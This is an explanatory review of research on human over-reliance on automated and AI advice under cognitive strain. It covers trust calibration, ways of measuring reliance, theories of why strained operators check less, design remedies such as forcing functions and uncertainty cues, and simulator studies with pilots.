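# Designs meant to keep operators checking AI advice under cognitive strain

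## What over-reliance and trust calibration mean, and how they are measured

Over-reliance on automated advice means following the advice when it is wrong. Researchers first described the problem in aviation and have since studied it in many other kinds of work, including medicine. Proposed remedies include asking for the user's own answer before showing the machine's, showing how confident the system is in each case, and making its advice quicker to check. Many of these remedies require some of the user's attention, and the common view is that people over-rely most when attention is short, such as late in a shift, under time pressure, or when doing two jobs at once. Researchers therefore need to find out separately whether strain does raise over-reliance, whether a given design lowers it in calm conditions, and whether the design still works under strain.

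In an invented example, a pathologist at the end of a long day has to estimate what share of the cells on a slide are tumour cells. Artificial intelligence (AI) software displays an estimate of 60 per cent beside the image. The true figure is 30 per cent, and the same pathologist, fresh and working alone, would have come close to it. But with more slides waiting, the pathologist glances at the image, finds 60 per cent plausible and enters it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 trained pathology experts make such estimates with and without AI, and with and without a time limit.

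Entering the 60 per cent is a commission error, which means acting on wrong automated advice. If the software instead marks suspicious regions but misses one, and the pathologist passes over the tumour because it is unmarked, that is an omission error. Automation bias, the tendency to let automated advice replace one's own search for evidence and weighing of it, leads to both. Complacency, a related term from research on monitoring, means watching an automated process less closely than it requires. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the evidence on automation bias and complacency in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and found that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention.

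Under-reliance means rejecting automated advice when it is right, as some paper-mill operators did in the 1980s when they refused to use automated controllers. Older work often calls over-reliance "misuse" and under-reliance "disuse", terms that go back to Parasuraman and Riley in 1997. Appropriate reliance means following right advice and rejecting wrong advice.

The pathologist's evening involved both cognitive load and cognitive strain. Cognitive load is the demand that tasks place on a person's limited attention and working memory. Cognitive strain is the state in which load, time pressure or fatigue leaves too little capacity for the task.

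### Trust and its calibration

Nobody can check everything a complex system does, so people rely on trust. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as "the attitude that an agent", which may be a person or a machine, "will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. Both conditions are necessary, because a pathologist would not need to trust software if its answer were obviously right or if nothing depended on it.

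Lee and See describe three ways people form this attitude. Analytic trust comes from reasoning about evidence, as when the pathologist remembers that the software tends to overestimate on inflamed tissue and works out what that implies for this slide. Analogical trust comes from putting the system into a category, such as products that a regulator has cleared or a respected colleague strongly recommends, and inferring that it is probably sound. Hearsay can strongly affect this kind of trust. In one experiment they cite, people responded more slowly to an alarm that had often been false, but a rumour that understated the false alarm rate removed this delay. Affective trust comes from feelings, such as the unease that lingers after the software was badly wrong last week.

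In Lee and See's model, these processes run at the same time, and feeling influences reasoning more than the reverse. Analytic trust demands the most thought. Lee and See doubt that it describes how trust usually develops, since experts seldom calculate consciously or compare every alternative. Emotion can guide behaviour when a person lacks the capacity for a reasoned choice, which is one reason to expect analytic trust to decline under strain.

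Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capability and distrust falls short of it. A good match on average is not enough, and Lee and See add two properties. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. If a system improves from 50 to 95 per cent accuracy and a user's trust hardly changes, resolution is poor. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. If software is right on 95 per cent of clean slides and 60 per cent of inflamed ones, and seven slides in ten are clean, it is right about 85 per cent of the time overall. A pathologist who expects 85 per cent accuracy on every slide is right on average but will accept too much of the software's advice on inflamed slides. Much of the research on case-by-case confidence displays addresses this problem.

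### Why less trust need not mean less reliance

Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is a behaviour. According to Lee and See, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and circumstances determine how far people act on that intention. Workload, time and self-confidence all affect whether trust leads to reliance. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. Time pressure can also lead people to rely on advice they don't trust when it is already on the screen. A pathologist who has lost faith in the software but has four minutes left for ten slides may go on accepting its estimates because there isn't time to assess the slides without it.

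Some direct evidence for this gap comes from *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026), which reviewed six empirical studies and concluded that falls in reported trust do not reliably bring matching falls in reliance. Only one of the six deliberately exposed people to AI errors and then tracked what they did. In that study, reliance dropped less than trust ratings. A second study varied the stakes, which affected stated trust more than they affected behaviour. The claim fits the theory well, but it rests on a small and mixed set of studies.

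Inferring trust from behaviour is just as risky. A person who follows wrong advice may trust the system too much, or may just want to get through the work. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) object to the word "over-reliance" for this reason. They argue that it implies a cause, and so encourages people to try remedies, such as training or new procedures, that may not address the real one. The word can still describe behaviour, as long as readers don't take it to imply a state of mind.

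### Counting followed and rejected advice

A study needs to measure over-reliance, under-reliance and decision accuracy. The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong advice that a person follows. The under-reliance rate is the share of right advice that a person rejects. Decision accuracy is the share of final decisions that are correct.

Suppose an AI advises on 100 cases and is wrong in 20. A user follows 12 of the 20 wrong answers and rejects 8 of the 80 right ones. The employer then issues a general warning that the AI makes mistakes. On the next 100 cases, the AI is again wrong in 20, and the user follows only 8 of the wrong answers but rejects 20 of the right ones.

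| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice followed, of 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Over-reliance rate | 60% | 40% |
| Right advice rejected, of 80 | 8 | 20 |
| Under-reliance rate | 10% | 25% |
| Cases in which the user follows the AI | 84 | 68 |
| Correct decisions, at best | 80 | 72 |

The last row shows the highest possible accuracy, because a user who rejects wrong advice can still replace it with another wrong answer. Over-reliance fell by a third after the warning, but even this maximum accuracy fell. The AI alone would have scored 80, so the user did not improve on its score before the warning and did worse than the AI afterward.

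The warning made the user more sceptical of all the advice. The share of right advice that the user followed fell by 15 percentage points and the share of wrong advice by 20, so the user became only slightly better at telling them apart. Because right advice was four times as common as wrong advice, the warning prevented 4 errors and caused 12. The warning could still be worth having if following wrong advice does more than three times as much harm as rejecting right advice, as it might when following wrong advice means missing a tumour and rejecting right advice means repeating a test.

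The result also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If it had been wrong in 50 cases out of 100, the same four rates would have produced at best 65 correct decisions before the warning and 67 or 68 after it. An experiment that gives people far more wrong advice than a real system would give them can therefore make a warning look useful when it would do harm in practice.

Published studies do not always report both over-reliance and under-reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance on AI. Thirteen reported over-reliance and eight reported under-reliance, so at least five reported only over-reliance. Eight studies also reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often people switched to its answer. Neither figure is very informative by itself. In the table, agreement fell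 from 84 to 68 cases, but a reader could not tell from those two numbers whether the change was an improvement.

Another problem is that users who follow wrong advice might have made the same mistake without it. If the user in the earlier example had already made the same mistake alone in 9 of the 12 cases where they followed wrong advice before the warning, the AI misled them in only 3. Rosbach and colleagues count only cases in which wrong advice overturns a correct first judgment, which helps explain why their rate is about 7 per cent when far higher over-reliance rates are reported elsewhere.

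Ten of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed use two measures, relative self-reliance and relative AI reliance. Relative self-reliance looks at cases where the person started out right and the AI was wrong, and measures how often the person stayed right. For example, a user who stayed right in 8 of 11 such cases would score 73 per cent. Relative AI reliance looks at cases where the person started out wrong and the AI was right, and measures how often the person switched to the right answer.

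These measures separate agreement caused by the advice from coincidental agreement, but they require a record of what the person thought first. Twenty of the 22 experiments obtained one by asking for an answer before showing the advice. This answer-first design has itself been proposed as a way to reduce over-reliance, so the measurement may change the behaviour it is meant to record. It also cannot be used to test an advice-first design, which shows the advice together with the case. Rosbach and colleagues instead had their experts judge the same images alone and then, at least two weeks later, with the AI. However, a person's judgment can drift between the two sessions for reasons unrelated to the advice.

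### Estimates and workload

When the answer is a number, "followed" and "rejected" are too crude. Researchers then use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from the first estimate towards the advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{initial estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial estimate}}$$

If the pathologist first says 30 per cent, sees the software's estimate of 60 and settles on 45, the weight is the 15-point shift divided by the 30-point gap, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the advice had no effect, and 1 means the pathologist adopted it outright. Moving about halfway is generally reasonable when the advice is well intentioned and independent of one's own estimate, according to work that Rosbach and colleagues cite, but people on average move only about 30 per cent of the way.

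The formula has no value when the advice equals the first estimate, since the denominator is then zero. A person who moves away from the advice gets a negative weight, and one who overshoots it gets a weight above 1. Many researchers trim such values to 0 or 1, which can hide how strongly some people react. An alternative version uses absolute distances and always falls between 0 and 1, but it loses the direction of the movement. With a first estimate of 30 and advice of 60, final estimates of 50 and 90 both score 0.67, even though the second is a much larger adjustment that overshoots the advice.

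Giving advice a high weight is appropriate when the advice is good, so the weight is evidence about over-reliance only when researchers calculate it separately for accurate and inaccurate advice. When the estimates are continuous, researchers must first decide how far off the advice has to be before it counts as wrong.

Researchers mostly measure strain by asking people about it. The best-known questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, along with their own effort, frustration and success. In the original procedure, they also choose which item mattered more in each possible pair, and these choices set the weights for an overall score. Many researchers skip that step and take a plain average of the six ratings.

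A workload score helps establish that a time limit or a second task made the work harder, but it is a poor guide to whether anyone was checking the AI's advice. Someone may report a light load because they accept every suggestion. A low load is also not always desirable. Young and Stanton have proposed that people's attentional capacity shrinks when a task demands too little of them.

### Disputes over measuring calibration

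If trust and reliance are different things, a study of trust calibration should compare trust with capability, but most do so only loosely. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, surveyed 96 studies, none of them conducted in the field. The most common method was to compare trust ratings between a more reliable and a less reliable system, and to treat trust as calibrated if people trusted the more reliable one more. But people can rank two systems correctly and still overtrust both, especially the less reliable one, as when they expect 95 per cent accuracy from a system that achieves 90 and 85 per cent from one that achieves 60.

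Some researchers correlate trust with reliability instead. This shows whether the two rise and fall together, but trust that is 20 points too high at every level of reliability would still correlate perfectly. Someone who overreacts to each change in reliability may also produce a strong correlation. Eighteen papers in the survey measured behaviour, comparing what people did with what they ideally should have done. In one of them, participants could search images for dangerous vehicles themselves or hand images over to an automated aid, and the researchers used the aid's reliability to work out how many images a person ought to hand over. This method identifies both too much and too little reliance, but it has the earlier difficulty, since people may hand over images to save effort.

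Wischnewski and colleagues attribute the problem to trust and system accuracy being measured on different scales. A trust rating of five out of seven doesn't correspond to any particular level of accuracy, so researchers can't subtract one from the other. They advise researchers to avoid simply comparing groups, to define over-trust and under-trust before collecting data, and to combine validated questionnaires with observed behaviour. Fike and colleagues also recommend measuring repeatedly, because a single rating after a single error cannot show whether reliance adjusts as a system's performance changes. None of the six studies in their review applied the formal methods that forecasters use to compare predicted probabilities with outcomes.

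Inconsistent terminology adds to the problem. Mehrotra and colleagues (2024) index their systematic review under "appropriate trust", "warranted trust", "justified trust" and "trust calibration". Raees and Papangelis complain that researchers use appropriate trust and appropriate reliance interchangeably, and they call for a standard set of behavioural measures that gives under-reliance as much attention as over-reliance.

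Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, agree that researchers measure calibration and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often people follow the AI, though the concepts differ. Their larger objection is that calibration assumes a known right answer and a fixed question. They imagine a hiker who follows correct advice about the shortest path, gets caught in a storm without shelter and is injured. The advice was trustworthy and the hiker's trust was well placed, but this doesn't settle whether the decision was good, because the hiker may have been wrong to ask for the shortest path.

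One proposed fix, from Guo and colleagues (2024), uses decision theory to compare people's reliance with that of an ideal decision-maker who updates beliefs rationally and knows the value of each outcome. Benk and Sokol reply that this works only once someone has settled the goals, the options and the value of each outcome, which they see as the hard part of many real decisions. Their argument is conceptual and includes no new data. It matters little for experiments in which the researcher knows the right answer to every case and the participant only has to find it. In a hospital, the answer may arrive weeks later or never, and someone has to establish which advice was wrong before calculating an over-reliance rate.

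## Theories of how cognitive strain changes checking

Strain could make people check AI advice less for several reasons. A tired or hurried person may fall back on quick judgment, may be attending to something else, or may decide that a check isn't worth the trouble. Researchers have based an account of over-reliance on each. The accounts overlap, but they lead to different remedies and different predictions about which remedies would still work when a person is overloaded.

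### Quick and slow thinking

Dual-process theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman pioneered, divides thinking into two kinds. System 1 is fast and automatic and takes little effort, because it uses heuristics, or mental shortcuts. System 2 is slow and deliberate. People use System 1 for most decisions because its answers are usually good enough and System 2 takes much more effort.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, apply the theory to AI advice. They think people form a general impression of the AI's competence and apply it to every case, whereas designers who attach an explanation to every recommendation assume that people will read each one and judge whether the reasoning holds. On Buçinca and colleagues' account, an explanation can raise reliance just by being there, because people take its presence as a sign of competence. *An Experimental Comparison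 of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), on AI-assisted writing, starts from the same premise and describes people as "cognitive misers" who prefer low-effort judgment to scrutiny.

Deliberate thinking needs time and working memory, so strain should make people rely more on general impressions. Even under strain, a pathologist would probably still notice at a glance if the software estimated 95 per cent tumour cells on a slide with hardly any. Plausible errors, such as an estimate of 60 per cent when the true figure is 30, are more dangerous. Expertise may give some protection because much of it is fast pattern recognition, but experts' shortcuts also go wrong.

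This theory suggests interrupting quick acceptance with a cognitive forcing function, an interface step that requires the user to think, wait or act first. The idea comes from medicine, where examples include checklists, a pause before settling on a diagnosis, and a rule that doctors explicitly rule out an alternative. Medical educators have also tried teaching clinicians about biases in advance, but according to research that Buçinca and colleagues cite, steps at the moment of decision improve diagnosis more.

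In *when are cognitive forcing functions interesting*, a post on a statistics blog, Jessica (2022) doubts that a successful interruption explains very much. People act thoughtlessly for different reasons, and the harder problems involve people who reason deliberately from a mistaken belief. A pathologist who has carefully concluded that software cleared by a regulator must be more accurate than any human will reach the same conclusion after a pause. Jessica suggests treating the effect of a plain interruption as a baseline, since it shows how much attention alone can achieve. There is little reason to adopt a new kind of explanation that does no better than a pause.

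### Attention that goes elsewhere

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey trace the problem to an earlier stage, before the operator reasons about the advice. They base this on their finding that manual tasks compete with the automation for attention. A pathologist who is also taking calls from an operating theatre may never look at a region that the software failed to mark, and careful reasoning about the advice would not reveal what was missed.

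The attentional account therefore explains omission errors well, though Parasuraman and Manzey also apply it to commission errors. They found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias.

The attentional account leads to a narrower prediction about strain than dual-process theory does. A second task should reduce checking, because it competes with the automation for attention. A single difficult case with no second task should reduce it less. The prediction for fatigue is less clear, because fatigue may reduce the attention available without diverting it to another task.

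### Weighing effort against benefit

A third explanation treats over-reliance as a choice. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh, often unconsciously, the benefit of engaging with a task against the effort it takes. Engaging means doing the task alone or verifying the AI's answer. Accepting the answer takes almost no effort but leaves the person exposed to the AI's mistakes. People do sometimes verify; for instance, they rarely send a suggested automatic reply to an important email from their boss.

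Verification cost is the time and effort needed to check whether a piece of advice is right. Vasconcelos and colleagues use it to explain why explanations had often failed to reduce over-reliance in earlier experiments. In one of these, participants judged the nutritional content of meals from photographs, and going through the AI's ingredient-by-ingredient explanation took about as much effort as judging the meal unaided. Because the explanation saved no work, it gave people no new reason to check the advice.

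In this account, strain makes checking more demanding. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar idea, that people have a limited mental "compute budget" and may accept a model's output without verifying it when a task exceeds that budget. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians had no time to work through explanations of individual predictions. The clinicians asked for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated, so that they could decide once whether to trust it instead of deciding for every patient.

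### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five studies with 731 online participants. Each participant saw a maze with four possible exits and a simulated AI's suggestion of the right one. The mazes measured 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. Larger mazes take much more effort to solve, but a highlighted path remains fairly easy to follow.

The AI was right 80 per cent of the time. People working alone in pilot studies had scored 83.5 per cent, so participants had no strong reason to defer to the AI as the better judge. When the AI was wrong, its highlighted path went through a wall. Participants practised with feedback, but in the main phase they didn't learn whether their answers were right. Random guessing would have matched the AI's wrong answer a quarter of the time.

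People given no explanation over-relied more in the medium mazes than in the easy ones. Highlighting the path reduced over-reliance in the hard mazes and made no clear difference in the easy ones, as the account predicts. It also made no clear difference in the medium mazes, where Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected a reduction. When they replaced the highlighted path with written directions ("left, up, right, up"), over-reliance was about as high as with no explanation, because reading the directions and tracing them through the maze saved too little work.

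An exploratory study made errors as obvious as possible by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this version followed none of the wrong advice. The group was very small, but the result suggests that over-reliance is not inevitable when people can see that the AI is wrong.

The 114 participants given hard mazes also over-relied less when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. In the last study, 76 participants chose repeatedly between 100 credits for working without an explanation and a smaller payment for working with one. The researchers changed the smaller payment after each choice to estimate how many credits people would give up for the explanation. Participants would give up about 17 credits more for a highlighted path in a medium maze than in an easy one, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

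These results are good evidence that effort and reward influence reliance. They are weaker evidence about strain, because none of the studies reduced participants' mental capacity. A person facing a large maze has more to do, but isn't necessarily tired or distracted. The explanations were also unrealistically good, because every wrong answer came with an explanation that visibly crossed a wall, while a real system's explanation can look sound even when its conclusion is wrong.

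Vasconcelos and colleagues also report two earlier preregistered studies in which people answered questions about either one paragraph of text or five. They found no large effect and stopped both studies early. They suspect that five paragraphs weren't much harder than one, because many participants said they had skimmed or searched for key words. This is plausible, but if researchers can decide afterwards that a task wasn't demanding enough, they can explain away any result that contradicts the theory. A stricter test would first measure how demanding people find checking, perhaps with the payment method from the last maze study, and then predict how much they would over-rely on the AI.

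### When a check pays

A simple formula captures the cost-benefit account. A check pays when

$$p \times d \times L > c$$

where *p* is the chance that the advice is wrong, *d* is the chance that a check would catch the error, *L* is the loss avoided by catching it, and *c* is the cost of checking, in the same units as the loss. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Situation | *p* | *d* | *L* | *c* | Expected benefit | Does a check pay? |
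|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.05 | 0.8 | 100 | 3 | 4 | Yes |
| Strained | 0.05 | 0.5 | 100 | 6 | 2.5 | No |
| Strained, with a cue marking the case as doubtful | 0.20 | 0.5 | 100 | 6 | 10 | Yes |

Strain makes checking less worthwhile because the pathologist misses more errors when checking and has less time to spare. A check is worthwhile when the chance of an error exceeds 3.75 per cent in calm conditions, or 12 per cent under strain. If a cue singles out cases with a 20 per cent error rate, checking them is worthwhile in both conditions.

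Such a cue can also lead users to stop checking the cases it leaves unmarked. Suppose the AI is wrong in 5 cases out of 100 and the cue marks 10 cases, including 2 of the errors. The other 3 errors are among the 90 unmarked cases, an error rate of 3.3 per cent, which is below even the calm threshold. A calm user who used to check everything and catch 4 of the 5 errors on average would now check only the marked cases and catch 1.6. A strained user would catch 1 error instead of none. By the formula, the calm user is still better off, because the effort saved by skipping 90 checks outweighs the harm from the extra missed errors, but an employer who cares mainly about missed tumours might disagree.

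The formula also assumes that people know *p*, but they have to learn it from experience. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) re-examined three experiments in which students classified ships with an automated aid. After every case, the students were told whether the aid had been right and estimated the chance that its next answer would be right. Their estimates followed the aid's true reliability but lagged behind it and never fully caught up, and the latest outcomes strongly influenced them. In one version of the task, reliability dropped from 90 to 30 per cent for 40 cases and then recovered, without warning.

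In the delta rule, one of the learning models that Strickland and colleagues compare, a user's estimate of the chance of an error moves a fixed fraction of the way towards each new outcome. If that fraction is one fifth and the user starts at 5 per cent, a single observed error raises the estimate to 24 per cent. Four correct answers then bring it down to just under 10 per cent. If users learn this way, the strained user in the illustration could check the next four cases and then stop, however risky the fifth case might be. Outside the laboratory, users who stop checking also stop finding errors, and they may take the lack of observed errors as proof that the system is reliable.

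### Five families of designs

Each part of the formula gives designers something to change, and the proposed designs fall into five families:

- **Forcing a check** requires the user to do something before accepting advice. Answer-first designs, compulsory delays and checklists belong here.
- **Showing where errors are likely** separates doubtful cases from safe ones, through confidence scores or warnings about particular cases. It changes the user's estimate of *p*.
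- **Making checks cheaper** lowers *c*, for example by displaying the evidence beside the advice or highlighting the path through a maze. It may raise *d* too.
- **Training** can improve people's ability to find errors, make them quicker at it, or correct their beliefs about how often the system fails.
- **Reducing or reallocating load** removes work or gives it to someone else, so that *c* and *d* return towards their calm values.

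Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, sort designs differently, by whether they provide information, engage the user's thinking or develop the user's skills. They class both confidence scores and explanations as information. The formula separates the two, because a confidence score changes how likely an error seems, while a good explanation makes the error easier to find. Their scheme also has no category for designs that reduce load.

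The table below applies each account to each family under strain. Most entries are inferences from the accounts' premises, since the accounts contain little about how particular designs would perform when users are overloaded.

| Family | Dual-process theory | Attentional account | Cost-benefit account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forcing a check | Interrupts quick acceptance, but users may lack the capacity for the analysis that should follow | Brings attention back to the advice and takes it from other tasks | Works if little extra effort remains after the forced step; otherwise users go through the motions |
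| Showing where errors are likely | Works if users can take in the cue at a glance | Works if users notice the cue; unmarked cases get less attention | Works if marked cases are risky enough to justify a strained check; unmarked cases get fewer checks |
| Making checks cheaper | Works if the error becomes obvious without analysis | Works by shortening the time away from other tasks, provided users look at all | Works once the cost falls below the expected benefit |
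| Training | Lessons about bias are hard to apply under strain; practised habits should last better | Does little | Works if it speeds up checks or corrects beliefs about the error rate |
| Reducing or reallocating load | Restores the capacity for analysis but doesn't prompt anyone to use it | Works best, because it removes the competition for attention | Makes checks cheaper and more effective, but users still skip those that don't pay |

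The accounts differ most on training. The attentional account gives little reason to expect training to help much, which is consistent with Parasuraman and Manzey's findings. The cost-benefit account allows for a larger effect, but the gain could still be limited. In the illustration, a check under strain has a cost of 6, and even perfect error detection would raise its expected benefit only to 5, so training that left checks just as slow would never make them worthwhile. If detection did not improve, a designer would have to cut the cost to below 2.5 to make checks worthwhile.

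Cues about likely errors seem the most promising, since all three accounts allow for a version that works under strain. However, in the formula a cue changes only the user's estimate of *p*, whereas real users may treat it as a substitute for checking. Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people difficult medical questions with answers from a language model. Displaying the model's uncertainty for each reasoning step led participants to do fewer web searches and follow fewer links, and displaying it word by word made them agree with the model more often. These participants were not under experimental strain, and a strained user would have even more reason to rely on the cue instead of checking.

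Reallocating load can create new monitoring work. Giving the pathologist's phone calls to a colleague removes the competition for attention, but giving them to an automated assistant leaves the pathologist with another machine to monitor.

### Prompts that compete for scarce capacity

The main problem with forcing operators to check AI advice is that the forced step takes time and thought. Operators under strain are already short of both, which is what made the step seem necessary.

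In an online experiment without added strain, Buçinca and colleagues tested three forcing functions, which lowered over-reliance on the AI. Participants either answered before seeing the AI's suggestion, clicked a button if they wanted to see it, or waited 30 seconds for it to appear. A pathologist with four minutes left for ten slides has 24 seconds per slide, so the suggestion would appear only after the time for that slide had run out. Clicking a button is quick, but working out an answer first takes the most thought of the three, and time pressure leaves the pathologist less capacity for it.

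Extra effort may also lead people to ignore good advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) uses the term "cognitive burden" for the recurring effort of processing AI advice and reconciling it with one's own view, and cites research in which people took less algorithmic advice as this burden grew. A hurried user who has just worked out an answer may keep it to avoid thinking about the disagreement. This would reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance.

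Supporters of forcing functions can reply that a compulsory step removes the choice to skip. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that forcing functions work by making it take more effort to rely on the AI. In the illustration, suppose that 5 of the 6 units of effort in a strained check go into forming an independent estimate and 1 into comparing it with the software's. An answer-first design requires the user to put in the first 5 units. The comparison then takes only 1 more unit and has an expected benefit of 2.5, so a user who would otherwise have skipped the check has good reason to finish it.

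This works only if the first answer reflects a real judgment. Software can require a number, but a pathologist can type 50 for every slide without looking at any of them. Over 100 strained cases, forced checks would also take 600 units of effort and save 250, and the difference would mean a longer queue, a more tired pathologist or a neglected second task. This would look like a success in an experiment that measures only over-reliance. The attentional account in particular implies that researchers should also measure performance on the other task.

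Buçinca and colleagues found that forcing functions helped people more if they scored high on need for cognition, a measure of how much a person enjoys and seeks effortful thinking. If strain makes thinking feel more effortful to everyone, strained users might respond more like people who score low. This extrapolates from a stable trait to a temporary state, though, and the trait doesn't always matter. Vasconcelos and colleagues found no clear sign that need for cognition changed how much a highlighted path helped in the hardest mazes.

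### When not checking is reasonable

All of this assumes that more checking would be better. If the AI is wrong in only 1 case out of 100, a calm check in the illustration has an expected benefit of 0.8, less than the 3 needed to justify it. A person who accepts every answer would have an over-reliance rate of 100 per cent but be right 99 per cent of the time, so calling this a bias seems odd. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that where an AI is much more accurate than people, removing the human from the decision may give the best results.

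Checking can also introduce errors. Suppose a checker catches 80 per cent of errors but wrongly overturns 1 per cent of correct advice. If one piece of advice in 100 is wrong, checking all 100 would prevent 0.8 errors on average and cause 0.99, so compulsory checking would lower accuracy even if it took no time or effort.

The case for checking is stronger when the person who does the check isn't the one who bears the loss from a missed error. A strained pathologist may reasonably skip a check that takes 6 units of effort and prevents an expected 2.5 units of harm. If a missed error would do the patient 300 units of harm instead of 100, the expected benefit is 7.5, and the hospital has grounds to insist on the check or to provide the time for it. Software with a low average error rate can also make frequent errors on some cases, as with the inflamed slides. A hospital can only know that its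 software is wrong in 1 case out of 100 if someone keeps checking at least a sample of its answers.

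## Simulator experiments with pilots and process operators

Someone has to notice when automation fails, even if it fails so rarely that skipping a check may be reasonable. Researchers have few safe chances to observe whether busy operators notice failures in real aircraft and process plants, so they stage failures in simulators. A participant does some tasks by hand while automation handles another, such as watching engine gauges. The automation works well until the participant is used to it, then misses a fault or gives a wrong instruction. The other instruments still show the true state of the system, so a participant who checks them can catch the failure. The researchers record how many failures participants catch and how long they take.

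### Monitoring alongside other tasks

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that automation makes people monitor poorly. Forty people flew a simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions. The share of malfunctions the routine caught stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

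After about 20 minutes, people with constant automation were catching far fewer of its failures than people whose automation varied. When monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently with either kind of automation. This supports the attentional account and is early evidence that one kind of strain, having several jobs at once, makes checking worse. A good track record can't fully explain the missed failures, because some of the people with constant automation had a routine that often missed malfunctions.

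Varying the reliability kept people alert, but no airline would make its equipment fail more often to achieve this, so researchers have looked for other ways to get the same effect.

### What an aid adds and what it costs

In *Automation*, a report to NASA on several years of experiments, Skitka compared people working with and without an automated aid to measure how having one can hurt performance. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes each. They tracked a target with a joystick, pressed a button at each waypoint on a map and responded when gauges entered a red zone. Half of them also had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction at another six. The researchers had told the students that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map never were.

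| | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid worked | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 events on which the aid failed | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, an over-reliance rate of 65 per cent. The aid still improved their overall score because it worked most of the time. If the gains and losses per event stayed the same, the aid would stop being worth having once it failed on about one event in five.

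These students estimated that the aid announced events correctly about 81 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent, and they similarly underestimated the accuracy of its instructions. Their over-reliance is therefore hard to explain as too much trust. The aid also did not noticeably lighten their work. Students in both groups found the task equally difficult, and those with the aid tracked the target no better.

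### Making people answer for their performance

Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and waypoints made more errors of both kinds. Telling operators that they will have to justify their performance might help. According to the cost-benefit account, this should work by raising the personal loss from a missed error.

In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested the effect of accountability in 1998 with professional pilots who flew aircraft with computerised cockpits. Imposing accountability made no significant difference to the pilots' performance, but pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only after the experiment, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

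Students have responded better to accountability instructions. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that students made fewer omission and commission errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was either 60 or 80 per cent reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those held accountable.

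Pilots may gain less from such an instruction than students in a laboratory, because pilots are already responsible for their passengers' safety, while students have no such responsibility until a researcher imposes one. If so, the student results are weak evidence of what another reminder would achieve in a cockpit or control room.

### Training about bias and prompts to verify

Skitka's group also tested training, prompts and a second crew member with 144 students, who formed 48 pairs and 48 one-person crews. The task and aid were like those in the first experiment, with six unannounced events and six wrong instructions. The researchers told a third of the crews that they could check the aid against the gauges and map, and another third that they must check every instruction. The rest also had to check every instruction, but first heard how people over-rely on automated aids, what omission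 and commission errors are, and how to avoid them. For half the crews, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction.

Crews who learned about the bias followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions (an over-reliance rate of 43 per cent), compared with 3.84 (64 per cent) for crews with ordinary training. Crews whom the researchers had only ordered to check followed 3.31, which was not significantly fewer than with ordinary training. The "Verify" prompt had no detectable effect. Adding the same word to every instruction doesn't help users tell doubtful instructions from safe ones or make them look at a gauge.

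Adding a second crew member also made no detectable difference, although both members were responsible for monitoring. Besides monitoring, the co-pilots had 75 multiplication problems to work through.

None of the measures changed the number of omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. A trained person can doubt a wrong instruction, but will notice an unannounced event only if they are already watching. The results cover only the two kinds of error, so students who learned about the bias may also have rejected more of the aid's correct instructions.

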